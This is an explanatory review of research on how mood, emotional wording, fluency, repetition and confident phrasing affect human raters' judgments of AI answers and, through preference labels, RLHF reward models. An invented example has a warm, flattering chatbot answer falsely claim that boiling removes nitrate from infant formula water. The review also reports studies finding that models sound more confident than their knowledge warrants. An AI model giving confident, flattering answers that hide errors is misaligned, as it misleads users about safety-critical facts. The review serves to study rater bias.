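# How Emotion and Fluency Shape Human Raters' Judgments of AI Answers

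## What raters do and how feelings could enter their judgments

Human raters score or compare the answers of AI systems. Some are paid and follow written instructions. Others are ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button or pick the better of two answers in a chat window. Developers use these ratings to rank models and to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Raters often lack the time or knowledge to check every claim in an answer, so they may judge whether it is true by how it reads and how it makes them feel. Psychologists studied this kind of substitution with trivia statements, marketing claims and political opinions long before chatbots existed, but research on AI answers is much newer.

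In an invented example, the parent of a newborn has a private well whose water is high in nitrate, and asks a chatbot whether boiling makes the water safe for mixing formula. One answer is a plain no. It explains that boiling kills germs but leaves the nitrate behind, in a higher concentration because some of the water evaporates, and it recommends bottled water instead. The other answer is warm and confident. It praises the parent for being careful and sympathizes about how frightening the first weeks can be. It then states flatly that one minute of hard boiling gets rid of both germs and nitrate, and gives sound advice about testing the well every year. Its only error is the claim about nitrate, which is what the parent wanted to know about.

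### From a choice to a trained model

Suppose a rater reads two answers to a question and picks the warmer one. The choice becomes a preference label, which records the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Many rating forms also ask how strongly the rater prefers the chosen answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes five- and eight-point scales that run from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. Developers commonly keep only the choice for training, so the record is the same whether the rater found the warm answer slightly friendlier or felt sure it was more accurate.

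Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, relies on preference labels. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that raters would probably favor. In the last step, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. The labels matter just as much in direct preference optimization, a common variant that, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, omits the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the labeled pairs.

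Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into a probability of winning:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A - r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))

Suppose the plain answer, A, has a score of 1.0 and the warm answer, B, has a score of 1.8. A minus B is -0.8, and the sigmoid of -0.8 is about 0.31, so the model predicts that 31% of raters will choose the plain answer and 69% the warm one. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 11.0 and 11.8 would give the same result.

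Training reverses this calculation, estimating the gap from the raters' choices. If 69 of 100 raters chose the warm answer, the gap that best fits their choices is the logarithm of 69/31, or 0.8. To find it, the training procedure assigns a loss to each label, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. At a gap of 0.8, the loss is 0.37 for a rater who chose the warm answer and 1.17 for a rater who chose the plain one. The procedure adjusts the scores to make the total loss over all labels as small as it can. This loss depends on the raters' choices, so the chemistry of nitrate affects the scores only if it influenced those choices.

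In the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the score stands for whatever aspects of an answer the annotator used to judge it. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, and that both may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, lists time pressure among the conditions behind a label and warns that a labeler may reward confidence in a wrong answer. A preference that many raters share can therefore become part of what the model is trained to produce, and further training can amplify it.

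Developers no longer rely only on human labels. They can often have a program check answers in mathematics and code, and AI systems now supply many of the preference labels that people once supplied. Lambert reports that AI-made preference data perform about as well as human data in academic comparisons, but that the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Human judgment counts most for questions like the one about the well, which has a right answer that a program can't check as it would a sum.

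### Why raters take shortcuts

To check the claim about nitrate, a rater would have to spend minutes finding a health agency's page, reading it and deciding whether it applies to this well. The rater would notice the warm answer's friendliness and how easily it reads on a first reading.

Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, divides the assessment of truth into five questions: whether a claim fits with other things the person knows, whether it is internally coherent, whether there is evidence for it, whether other people believe it, and whether its source is credible. A person can answer each question slowly, by looking up relevant facts, or quickly, by noticing how easy the claim is to process. Ease carries some information about truth, because familiar, coherent material that agrees with what a person knows is easier to process.

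How well fluency indicates accuracy depends on who wrote the text. A confused person often writes confused prose, but language models write smoothly even when their facts are wrong. For this reason, *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on how to run human evaluations, argues that evaluators must separate style from substance, because readers can mistake fluency for usefulness or truth.

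One study of people judging AI answers fits this account. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators assessed answers from several anonymized chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks grew denser and checking took more effort, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. But the scoring forms also differed between rounds, so workload alone may not explain the change.

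### Feelings as information

Ease of reading is one of several experiences that a person might treat as evidence. *Feelings-as-Information Theory* (Schwarz, 2010) gives the most developed account of how this happens. According to the theory, people form a judgment partly by asking themselves, "How do I feel about this?" They then use the feeling like any other information, giving it weight when it seems relevant and dropping it when they think it came from something other than what they are judging.

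In the founding experiment, from 1983, Schwarz and Gerald Clore put participants in a happy or sad mood by asking them to recall and describe a happy or sad event, then asked how satisfied they were with their lives. The experimenters told some participants that the odd little room they sat in tended to make people feel elated, and told others that it tended to make people feel depressed. Sad participants reported lower life satisfaction unless they could blame the room for their mood, and the effect was stronger if they had been told that the room made people elated. Participants who blamed the room had also just recalled a sad event, so the memories alone could not explain the result. Their judgments depended on the feeling and what they took it to be about. Happy moods showed no such pattern.

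The better-known companion study is weaker. Schwarz and Clore telephoned students on sunny and rainy days and found lower life satisfaction in the rain, unless the interviewer had first mentioned the weather. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) reviewed later evidence, including an American sample of one million people in which the weather had no effect on life satisfaction. Simonsohn also considered the original effect implausibly large. At 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, it was slightly larger than the gap between the newly married and the newly widowed. He concludes that the weather finding does not hold up, but that the theory behind it may still be right. Participants in both 1983 studies were judging their own lives, not the truth of a statement or an AI answer.

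According to Schwarz, people rely more on their feelings when they are short of time, have little motivation to think hard, know little about the subject, or have little other information. Paid raters working through a queue of unfamiliar topics seem to meet several of these conditions, though this is an inference from laboratory work on other tasks.

Feelings should mislead a rater chiefly when they come from something unrelated to truth. A rater who is cheerful after good news may read a warm answer and think the answer caused the pleasant feeling. Psychologists call this feeling incidental, whereas an integral feeling comes from the thing being judged. People are better at noticing a feeling than at identifying its source, so they tend to assume it is about whatever is in front of them.

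Integral feelings can also mislead when people use them to answer the wrong question. The reassurance that the warm answer produces is good evidence that the parent will find it comforting, but it is no evidence about nitrate. In an experiment by Leonard Martin and colleagues, which Schwarz recounts, the same mood led to opposite decisions depending on the question people considered. The experimenters asked happy and sad people to list birds. Happy people stopped sooner than sad people when told to consider whether they were satisfied with what they had done, but went on longer when told to consider whether they were enjoying the task.

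Psychologists disagree about how far to distrust this process. Joseph Forgas argued that affect can guide a judgment only through mistaken inference, so relying on it would be dysfunctional. Schwarz replies that Forgas confuses the method with the theory. Experimenters induce incidental feelings to separate the effect of a feeling from that of other information, he says, but the theory also covers integral feelings, which provide valid and useful information. For example, a claim that clashes with what a person already knows tends to feel wrong. A rater who knows some chemistry might feel that something is wrong with the idea of boiling nitrate away, and would do well to heed that feeling.

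### Four things that the word "emotion" can cover

Affect is the general word for feeling, from moods to simple liking and disliking. Studies of raters and readers vary four things that are easy to run together:

- Mood is the feeling a person already has before reading an item. It is diffuse, may last for hours and has no clear object; one is "in" a bad mood but angry "about" something.
- An emotional reaction is the feeling that the item itself produces. It has an object, rises quickly and fades.
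- Emotional language is wording that expresses feeling, whatever the reader feels.
- Processing fluency is the ease with which a person perceives or understands something.

Any of them can occur without the others. The sympathy in the warm answer is emotional language even if a tired rater feels nothing. The flat sentence "Nitrate can reduce the oxygen in an infant's blood" contains no emotional wording but may badly frighten a parent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) stress in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that software that scores a text's sentiment measures only its language.

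Fluency, or ease of processing, is mildly pleasant but is not an emotion. People also misread its source. In one experiment that Schwarz describes, readers expected an exercise routine to be more demanding when its instructions were in a hard-to-read font. Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, which is the usual explanation for the illusory truth effect, in which people come to believe statements they have encountered before.

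Mood is a particular worry for preference data because it belongs to the rater, not the answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk rewrite the Bradley-Terry formula so that each score depends on the rater's state as well as the answer. If rested raters choose the warm answer half the time, distressed raters choose it 80% of the time, and each group supplies half the labels, the warm answer wins 65% of comparisons. A standard reward model, which has no term for the rater's state, then scores the warm answer about 0.6 higher than the alternative. A larger dataset removes the effects of raters' states if they vary at random and cancel out, but not if working conditions push many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of strain among such workers concerns content moderation, not ranking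 answers.

### Believing, rating, trusting and choosing

A rater can respond to the warm answer in at least four ways. The rater may believe its claim about nitrate, which is a credibility judgment, an estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. The rater may also give the answer a high score for quality. The rater may come to trust the chatbot and follow its next piece of advice with less checking, or may choose the warm answer over the plain one. These responses often occur together, but none guarantees the others.

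A rater may choose the kinder answer without thinking it is more accurate. Someone who suspects that the nitrate claim is wrong may still find the plain answer too curt for a frightened parent, or may read an instruction to pick the "better" response as including tone as well as accuracy. The resulting label is the same as one from a rater who believed the claim.

The halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in 1920, is the spread of one overall impression into ratings of separate qualities. A rater shows it when they like a warm answer as a whole and then give it full marks for accuracy without checking. In the study by Oliveira and colleagues, evaluators often conflated correctness with relevance, consistency and other criteria that the forms listed separately. Elangovan and colleagues attribute the confusion of fluency with truth to the halo effect. They also found that 9 of 19 papers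 sampled from leading medical journals had measured the correctness or completeness of AI answers with scales that record the evaluator's perception. A high average on such a scale may partly reflect how much the evaluators liked the answers.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalyzed a public dataset in which 1,396 people first stated what mattered to them in AI answers and then rated 29,347 answers. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average importance was 89.6 for helpfulness, 88.7 for factual content and 86.8 for fluent writing. However, the ratings of the answers tracked features the survey had not mentioned, such as length, formatting and the language of refusals, at least as closely as they tracked text measures of the qualities people had named. Those text measures may have missed what readers were responding to, since participants who valued a quality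 did favor models that other participants perceived as strong on it. The result therefore does not prove that people care less about facts than they say. A preference for fluent writing is also not in itself an error, since people openly value it.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, compared people's impressions of a model with the quality of the work they did with it. The 162 participants made images, wrote outreach messages and invented acronyms with one of six models, after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated its abilities. Changes in how useful and intelligent the model seemed were linked to whether it had met expectations and how confident participants had become in working with it, but not to the quality of the finished work, as graded by another AI system. The tasks had little to do with factual accuracy, so the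 findings apply to people's impressions of a model, not to whether they believe its claims.

### Truth discernment

A treatment can make people more skeptical without making them better judges. Truth discernment is the difference between how much people believe true items and how much they believe false ones. Suppose raters believe 70% of true items and 40% of false items, a gap of 30 points. If a warning about AI errors lowers these figures to 60% and 30%, the raters accept fewer falsehoods but also reject more truths, and the gap is still 30 points. With equal numbers of true and false items, they judge 65% correctly both before and after the warning. If the warning had lowered only belief in false items, to 30%, the gap would have widened to 40 points.

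Warm wording can distort comparisons between answers even when it doesn't change discernment, the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones. Suppose it adds 10 percentage points to belief in any claim, so that belief in true and false claims is 80% and 50% among warm answers, and 70% and 40% among plain ones. Discernment is 30 points in both groups. But the rater with the question about the well is comparing a plain true answer with a warm false one, and belief in the true answer is only 20 points higher.

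## Fluent and confident wording as a cue to truth

How easy an answer is to read and how confident it sounds are separate features. "Boiling may not remove nitrate" is about as easy to read as "Boiling does not remove nitrate", but it sounds less confident. Many experiments on AI answers change both features together, and some also change the answer's length or content. Higher ratings for a polished answer therefore do not prove that ease of reading caused them.

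### How ease becomes a sense of truth

A sentence can be easy to process because the print is clear, because it agrees with what the reader believes, or because the reader has read it before. According to Schwarz, these causes feel much the same, and readers explain the ease by applying whatever belief about the mind fits the question they are asked. For example, people know that familiar things are easier to process than new ones. When experimenters ask whether they have seen an item before, they therefore "recognize" new items that appeared with unusual clarity. When experimenters ask how clearly an item appeared, they overestimate the clarity of items they have seen before.

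Being asked whether a sentence is true can similarly lead readers to infer that it is easy to understand because it is true. Once that explanation comes to mind, the answer seems obvious, and they stop looking for other reasons the sentence was easy to understand. A rater with the question about the well has probably heard many times that boiling makes water safe, which is true of germs, so the false claim about nitrate may seem right.

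Schwarz adds that people notice changes in ease more than constant ease, so the effect should be stronger when the same person sees both easy and difficult items. Raters who compare two AI answers side by side are in that position.

### Repeated statements

The best evidence that ease affects belief comes from repetition. In 1977 the psychologist Lynn Hasher and colleagues had college students rate the validity of 60 statements across three sessions, two weeks apart. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) recounts that some statements were repeated in later sessions and others appeared only once. One false statement, cited in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, was that divorce is found only in technically advanced societies. The students rated repeated statements higher than new ones, whether the statements were true or false. This was the first demonstration of the illusory truth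 effect.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unreported. After correcting for this, they estimated that earlier exposure to a statement raises its average truth rating by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings on a six-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, that would be a little over 0.4 points. They judged only 43 of the studies to be at low risk of bias, mainly because most researchers had not registered their plans in advance, but the other studies did not report significantly larger effects.

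The effect of repetition on belief was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Repetition therefore seems to raise belief in both without clearly changing how well people tell them apart. Statements that kept only the gist of the original produced at least as large an effect as exact repeats. For news headlines the effect was 0.17, less than half as large as for trivia. Ye and colleagues suggest that the look of social media may put readers on guard, and that experimenters chose many of the headlines without making sure they were ambiguous.

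The later effect depended heavily on what people did when they first encountered a statement. It was 0.47 if they had simply read the statement and 0.42 if they had done an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting it was. If they had judged its truth, the effect was only 0.10, and the confidence interval included zero. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found the same pattern with advertising claims. General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference.

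Being asked to judge accuracy does not necessarily protect raters from the effect of repetition. Participants in all these experiments judged truth at the end, and those who had first read the statements casually still believed the repeated ones more. A rater who has heard a misconception for years in everyday life is in much the same position when it appears in an AI answer. Judging whether statements are true when first reading them helps, but the benefit seems to disappear after about two days.

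Ease seems to matter even to readers who have time to think or know the subject. The effect was about the same when participants had five seconds or less to judge a statement (0.42) as when they set their own pace (0.37). Earlier experiments reviewed by Ye and colleagues also found it in people who were paid for accuracy and in people who knew enough to reject the statement.

Psychologists still debate why repetition makes a statement seem truer. The usual explanation is fluency: repeated statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. In support of this, experimenters have reversed the effect by leading participants to associate ease with falsehood. Referential theory offers another explanation, which may also be true. It holds that a statement activates related ideas in memory and that repetition strengthens the links between them, making the statement seem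 more coherent.

*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* uses response times to study the effect. In its mathematical model, a person gradually accumulates evidence until they have enough to answer "true" or "false". In an experiment with 81 people, repetition made questions quicker to read and biased people toward "true" from the start, but it did not speed up the accumulation of evidence while they judged the answers. Repetition also raises ratings of liking and importance. As *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* points out, most studies of illusory truth asked only about truth, so they cannot show how much of the effect is specific to truth.

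### Clear print and concrete wording

Repetition affects memory as well as ease of reading, so researchers looked for ways to make a statement easier to read without repeating it. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", such as "Osorno is in Chile". Half were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stood out against the white background, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students called the hard-to-read statements true at about the rate expected from guessing, and the easy ones significantly more often. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, which is roughly a third of the repetition effect.

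Later work has cast doubt on the effect of print contrast on judgments of truth. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies based on a 2008 experiment in which a sudden switch from faint to clear print had made statements seem truer. Participants read the clear statements faster, so the change in print did make reading easier. Yet neither clear print nor a sudden switch to it affected their judgments of truth. After combining their data with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of print contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought. Their result also weakens the case that changes in ease are especially influential, at least for print.

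The evidence that concrete wording makes statements more believable is also weak. In 2010 Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke reported that people were more likely to believe "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" than a version saying the play "is by" Dickens. (Both are false, as Gotthold Ephraim Lessing wrote the play.) They reasoned that a verb like "wrote" calls up a vivid image that seems easy to verify. They found an effect of 0.48 among 46 participants. *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, 2019) repeated the experiment with guidance from the original researchers and found effects of 0.08 among 246 people tested in person and 0.11 among 220 tested online. Both confidence intervals included zero.

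Of the sources of ease covered here, therefore, only repetition has an effect on belief that has held up well. None of these experiments varied the features that make AI text smooth, such as correct grammar, clear organization and easy transitions between paragraphs. These features could plausibly make claims more believable too, but the failures with print and wording are a reason not to assume that every kind of ease has the same effect.

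### When ease is a good sign

Some researchers object to calling the effect an illusion. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to argue that people are right to believe repeated statements more when most of the information they encounter is good. In the model, doing so makes beliefs more accurate if a source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors.

Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and its errors on different occasions are independent. A listener who knows nothing else should be 80% sure of an answer after hearing it once. If the source gives the same answer on a second occasion, it was either right both times (probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or wrong both times (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so the listener should now be 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 94% sure. The second hearing would add nothing if the source were always right, or right only half the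 time.

The assumption of independence can fail for chatbots. A model that gives the same wrong answer about nitrate on Monday and Tuesday may be repeating one error it learned in training, in which case the second answer adds little evidence.

The broader defense of using fluency as a cue to truth is that people meet true statements more often than false ones, which makes the true ones easier to process. Suppose half of all statements are true, and 60% of true statements and 40% of false ones feel easy to process. A statement that feels easy then has a 60% chance of being true. Now suppose a language model rewrites all the statements so smoothly that 90% of both the true and the false ones feel easy. The chance that an easy statement is true falls to 50%, so ease no longer helps the reader judge whether it is true.

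AI text seems easier to read than much human writing. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts, one human and one AI-generated, and found the human text more readable in only about 30% of pairs. They also tended to assume the more readable text was the human one.

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that polished prose used to be some evidence of care because it took effort, but language models have removed almost all of that effort. In an experiment with 81 people, participants gave fluent false text an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference that chance could easily explain. This comparison shows that participants were poor at telling true text from false. Testing whether fluency was the cause would also require showing people the same claims in clumsier prose.

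### Flawed answers in smooth prose

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how raters weigh factual errors against language errors. They chose 40 questions that need no special expertise and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 12 answers to each. Some answers were correct. Some contained one minor factual error, several minor ones or several major ones. Others had no factual errors but contained the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each of these six types came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. For a question about stress, the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute playing and yoga. Wu and Aji reviewed the answers and edited those where GPT-4 had left out the intended mistakes.

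Wu and Aji paired each type of answer with every other type, in both orders, for 12 × 11 × 40 = 5,280 comparisons. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 377 workers picked the better answer or declared a tie. Twenty people with at least a master's degree, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200 pairs under the same instructions. Both groups therefore judged which answer was better overall rather than which was more credible.

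Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Every type of answer starts at about 1000 points and gains or loses points with each comparison. The expected score of answer A against answer B, counting a win as 1 and a tie as one half, follows the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B - R_A) / 400))

A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 50 points gives 0.57.

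| Type of answer | Crowd workers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct facts, spelling errors, about 100 words | 1041 | 1138 |
| Correct facts, grammatical errors, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
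| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Crowd workers rated an answer with several major factual errors 66 points below a long correct one. They rated a correct but ungrammatical answer 76 points below the long correct one and a short correct answer 121 points below it, so the answer with major errors ranked above both. Their preferences were weak, though. The formula gives the long correct answer an expected score of only 0.59 against the one with major errors, which suggests many workers did not notice the errors or did not check for them.

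Experts penalized false claims much more heavily. Major errors lowered an answer's rating from experts by 270 points, compared with only 54 for bad grammar, and the correct answer had an expected score of 0.83 against the one with major errors. Experts rated an answer with one minor error slightly above a correct but ungrammatical one, but there were so few expert comparisons that the difference may be due to chance.

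These choices show that style matters to raters, but not that good writing made false claims seem true. Wu and Aji came closer to testing that by asking raters to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. Among long answers with no factual errors, bad grammar lowered the accuracy rating from 1056 to 1015 among crowd workers and from 1180 to 1076 among experts. Raters may have mistaken clumsy writing for bad information, although bad grammar can also make a claim unclear. The crowd workers paid little attention to the facts, giving short correct answers an accuracy rating of 963 and short answers with major errors 955.

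### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, looked more closely at what a single quality score contains. They collected 900 outputs, most of them from four language models and the rest written by people. The tasks were to summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer "how to" questions. One group of crowdworkers rated each output's overall quality from 1 to 5, by whatever standards they thought important. Another group answered yes or no to whether it had each of ten types of error:

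- harmful or offensive content
- bad grammar or spelling
- opinions or offers of action that go beyond what a chatbot can do
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- failure to follow the requested format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual error
- inconsistency with information in the request
- self-contradiction

Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the quality score, and found that six of the ten had some effect. Refusal lowered scores the most, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request had much smaller effects. The four types with no measurable effect were the rarest, each appearing in fewer than 1% of outputs, so the study cannot show that raters would ignore harmful or ungrammatical text if it were more common. Raters agreed least about factual errors, with agreement of 0.64 compared with 0.94 for refusals,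 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

In one test, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the same model had written for a different request. Such an answer, like a summary of the wrong article, should score badly for relevance, but the mismatch does not make its statements false. The researchers told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters correctly marked the mismatched answers as irrelevant without marking them down for repetition or formatting, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. The researchers suspect a halo effect, in which raters' early impression of an answer influences their judgment of particular errors. The test did not vary fluency, so it shows how a bad impression can spread to judgments of accuracy, but it does not show that fluency creates the impression.

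For the main experiment, Hosking and colleagues produced 1,500 new outputs. They gave the models hidden instructions to be cautious and uncertain, to be authoritative and persuasive, to use short and simple words, or to use long words and technical terms. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated overall quality, marked errors, and scored how assertive and complex each output was. The instructions might have changed how many errors the models actually made, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each error type themselves.

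The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did. They missed more errors in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They reported a higher rate of factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without a special instruction, while the researchers found a lower rate. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Refusals made up 24% of the cautious answers, compared with 3.5% of those written without a special instruction, but Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of this comparison.

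This is good evidence that assertiveness affects whether raters notice errors. Its main weakness is that the researchers expected this result and also decided what counted as an error, and they acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased. The instructions also changed the content of the answers, so raters were not judging the same claims in confident and hesitant wording.

Complex language did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors did not vary significantly with complexity, although the researchers found fewer errors in the complex answers. A simple fluency account predicts that hard words make an answer seem less accurate. Hosking and colleagues had instead expected complex language to make the writer seem knowledgeable. The two effects may have canceled out, but the experiment does not directly support the idea that easier answers seem truer.

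Rated quality had a strong correlation with assertiveness (0.68, corresponding to 46% of the variation in quality scores) and a correlation of 0.53 with complexity. Assertiveness and complexity also tended to go together. The correlation with assertiveness does not show whether raters liked answers because they were assertive or heard more confidence in answers they already thought were good. The relationship between assertiveness and rated quality varied between models, and some produced answers of similar rated quality with less assertiveness, so raters do not require a confident tone to like an answer.

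### Newer experiments on confidence, length and polish

The models in these studies are several generations old, but later experiments have found that wording still affects belief. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the confidence and length of AI explanations separately. Participants were more confident in answers that came with "I am somewhat sure" than with "I am not sure", and most confident when the wording expressed high confidence. In each of three versions of the experiment, the data were more than 100 times as likely if these differences were real as if they were not.

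The length of explanations had a separate effect on trust. Participants trusted answers with long explanations more than answers with short ones, and trusted those with short explanations more than answers with only a statement of confidence. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Long explanations take more work to read, so processing fluency probably does not explain the effect. People may instead take detail as a sign that the writer knows the subject. Length is also one of the features whose effects analysts try to remove from ratings statistically.

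Similar results appear when people act on an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made participants rely more on the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong and gave an explanation, only 17.2% of participants' own final answers were correct, a lower rate than when it gave none. Explanations also made participants more confident in their final answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) instead measured how well 28 people could predict what GPT-4 would say next. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. An explanation adds content as well as fluent wording, so neither experiment isolates the effect of fluency.

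In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI systems passed texts about artificial sweeteners along a chain, and readers then compared the originals with the final versions. Hedged language became more assertive along the way, which could explain why readers found the final version of a cautious text more credible. But they also found the final version of an already assertive text more credible, which suggests that polish helped somewhat. The rewriting may have changed the content too. Readers' intentions to act on the texts did not rise as much, so the gain in credibility may have less effect on what people do.

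Believing a confident answer more than a hesitant one can be reasonable. If a speaker hedges when unsure, listeners who heed the hedges will judge better than those who ignore them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this in a joint task in which people accepted or rejected an AI partner's moves. When the experimenters hedged all the wrong moves and no others, people accepted 34% of the wrong moves instead of 59%. They accepted 74% of correct moves instead of 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The gap in acceptance between correct and wrong moves doubled from 20 points to 40. Estimates of how likely the hedged moves were to be correct also fell, by 17 points.

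The results were less encouraging when the hedges were based on the AI system's own uncertainty. Only 69% of these hedges fell on wrong moves. Acceptance of hedged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of hedged correct moves fell further, from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of unhedged wrong moves rose from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the absence of a hedge as a sign of safety. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the number of moves was small, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

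How well chatbots' hedges reflect their knowledge therefore matters as much as how people respond to those hedges. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research showing that language models favor helpful, decisive answers and hedge little. In one 2023 study it covers, models gave an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes more recent findings that expressions of doubt are common in AI text but do not reliably track the model's underlying certainty. A rater who rewards confident wording may therefore be rewarding the model's usual style, even if rewarding such wording would make sense with a careful human expert.

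Developers can also show confidence outside the text, for example as a percentage or a label. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants judged correct and incorrect chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, with indicators of high or low confidence. On average, they rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.77 and of incorrect ones 3.62. The experimenters had attached high and low confidence to both correct and incorrect answers, so the indicators could not have helped participants overall. The confidence level had a statistically clear effect on trust but accounted for only about 0.4% of its variation. This effect was much weaker than the correlation between assertiveness and quality in the study by Hosking and colleagues, where confidence was part of the answer's wording and raters scored the whole answer.

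## What emotion does to judgments of truth

Psychologists disagree about whether emotion makes people more gullible. Many misinformation researchers think strong feelings keep people from thinking carefully, so they accept claims they would otherwise question. Others argue that people see emotional wording as a sign that someone is trying to manipulate them, so they believe the claim less. Both views have some support from experiments with large samples.

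Most of this evidence comes from people judging news headlines, not AI answers. The headlines are short and often political, and the false ones are implausible enough that most participants reject them. Some researchers measured participants' moods at the start of the task or told participants to trust their feelings, while others changed the wording of the claim.

### Mood and reliance on emotion

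In *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020) began by asking 409 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions "at this moment". Participants then rated the accuracy of 20 headlines from social media on a four-point scale. Half of the headlines were true. Half favored the Democrats, and the other half favored the Republicans.

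Martel and colleagues found that people in stronger moods, good or bad, believed false headlines more. They estimated that belief in false headlines was 0.50 points above the bottom of the scale for people with the least negative mood and 1.45 points above it for those with the most. For positive mood, the estimates were 0.34 and 0.96. Belief in true headlines hardly varied with mood, so people in stronger moods were worse at telling true headlines from false ones. The main exceptions were feeling interested, alert, determined or attentive, which have more to do with concentration than emotion.

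These results are correlations, and carelessness could produce some of them. Most participants reported little emotion, so a person who clicked at random would seem more emotional than average and would also overrate the accuracy of false headlines. Martel and colleagues point out that carelessness might also link feeling attentive to poor discernment, and they found no such link. But random clicking would inflate reports of rare feelings, such as shame, more than reports of common ones, such as attentiveness, so carelessness could still explain some of the results.

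The same researchers then ran four experiments with 3,884 people in total. They told one group, "Please assess the news headlines by relying on emotion, rather than reason." They told another group the reverse. Three of the experiments also had a control group that received neither instruction, and the same three included true headlines as well as false ones. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). Because chance decided who received which instruction, differences between the groups show what the instructions caused. The researchers' statistical model gives these average ratings:

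| Instruction | False headlines | True headlines | Truth discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on emotion | 2.32 | 3.53 | 1.21 |
| Neither | 2.20 | 3.51 | 1.31 |
| Rely on reason | 2.23 | 3.55 | 1.32 |

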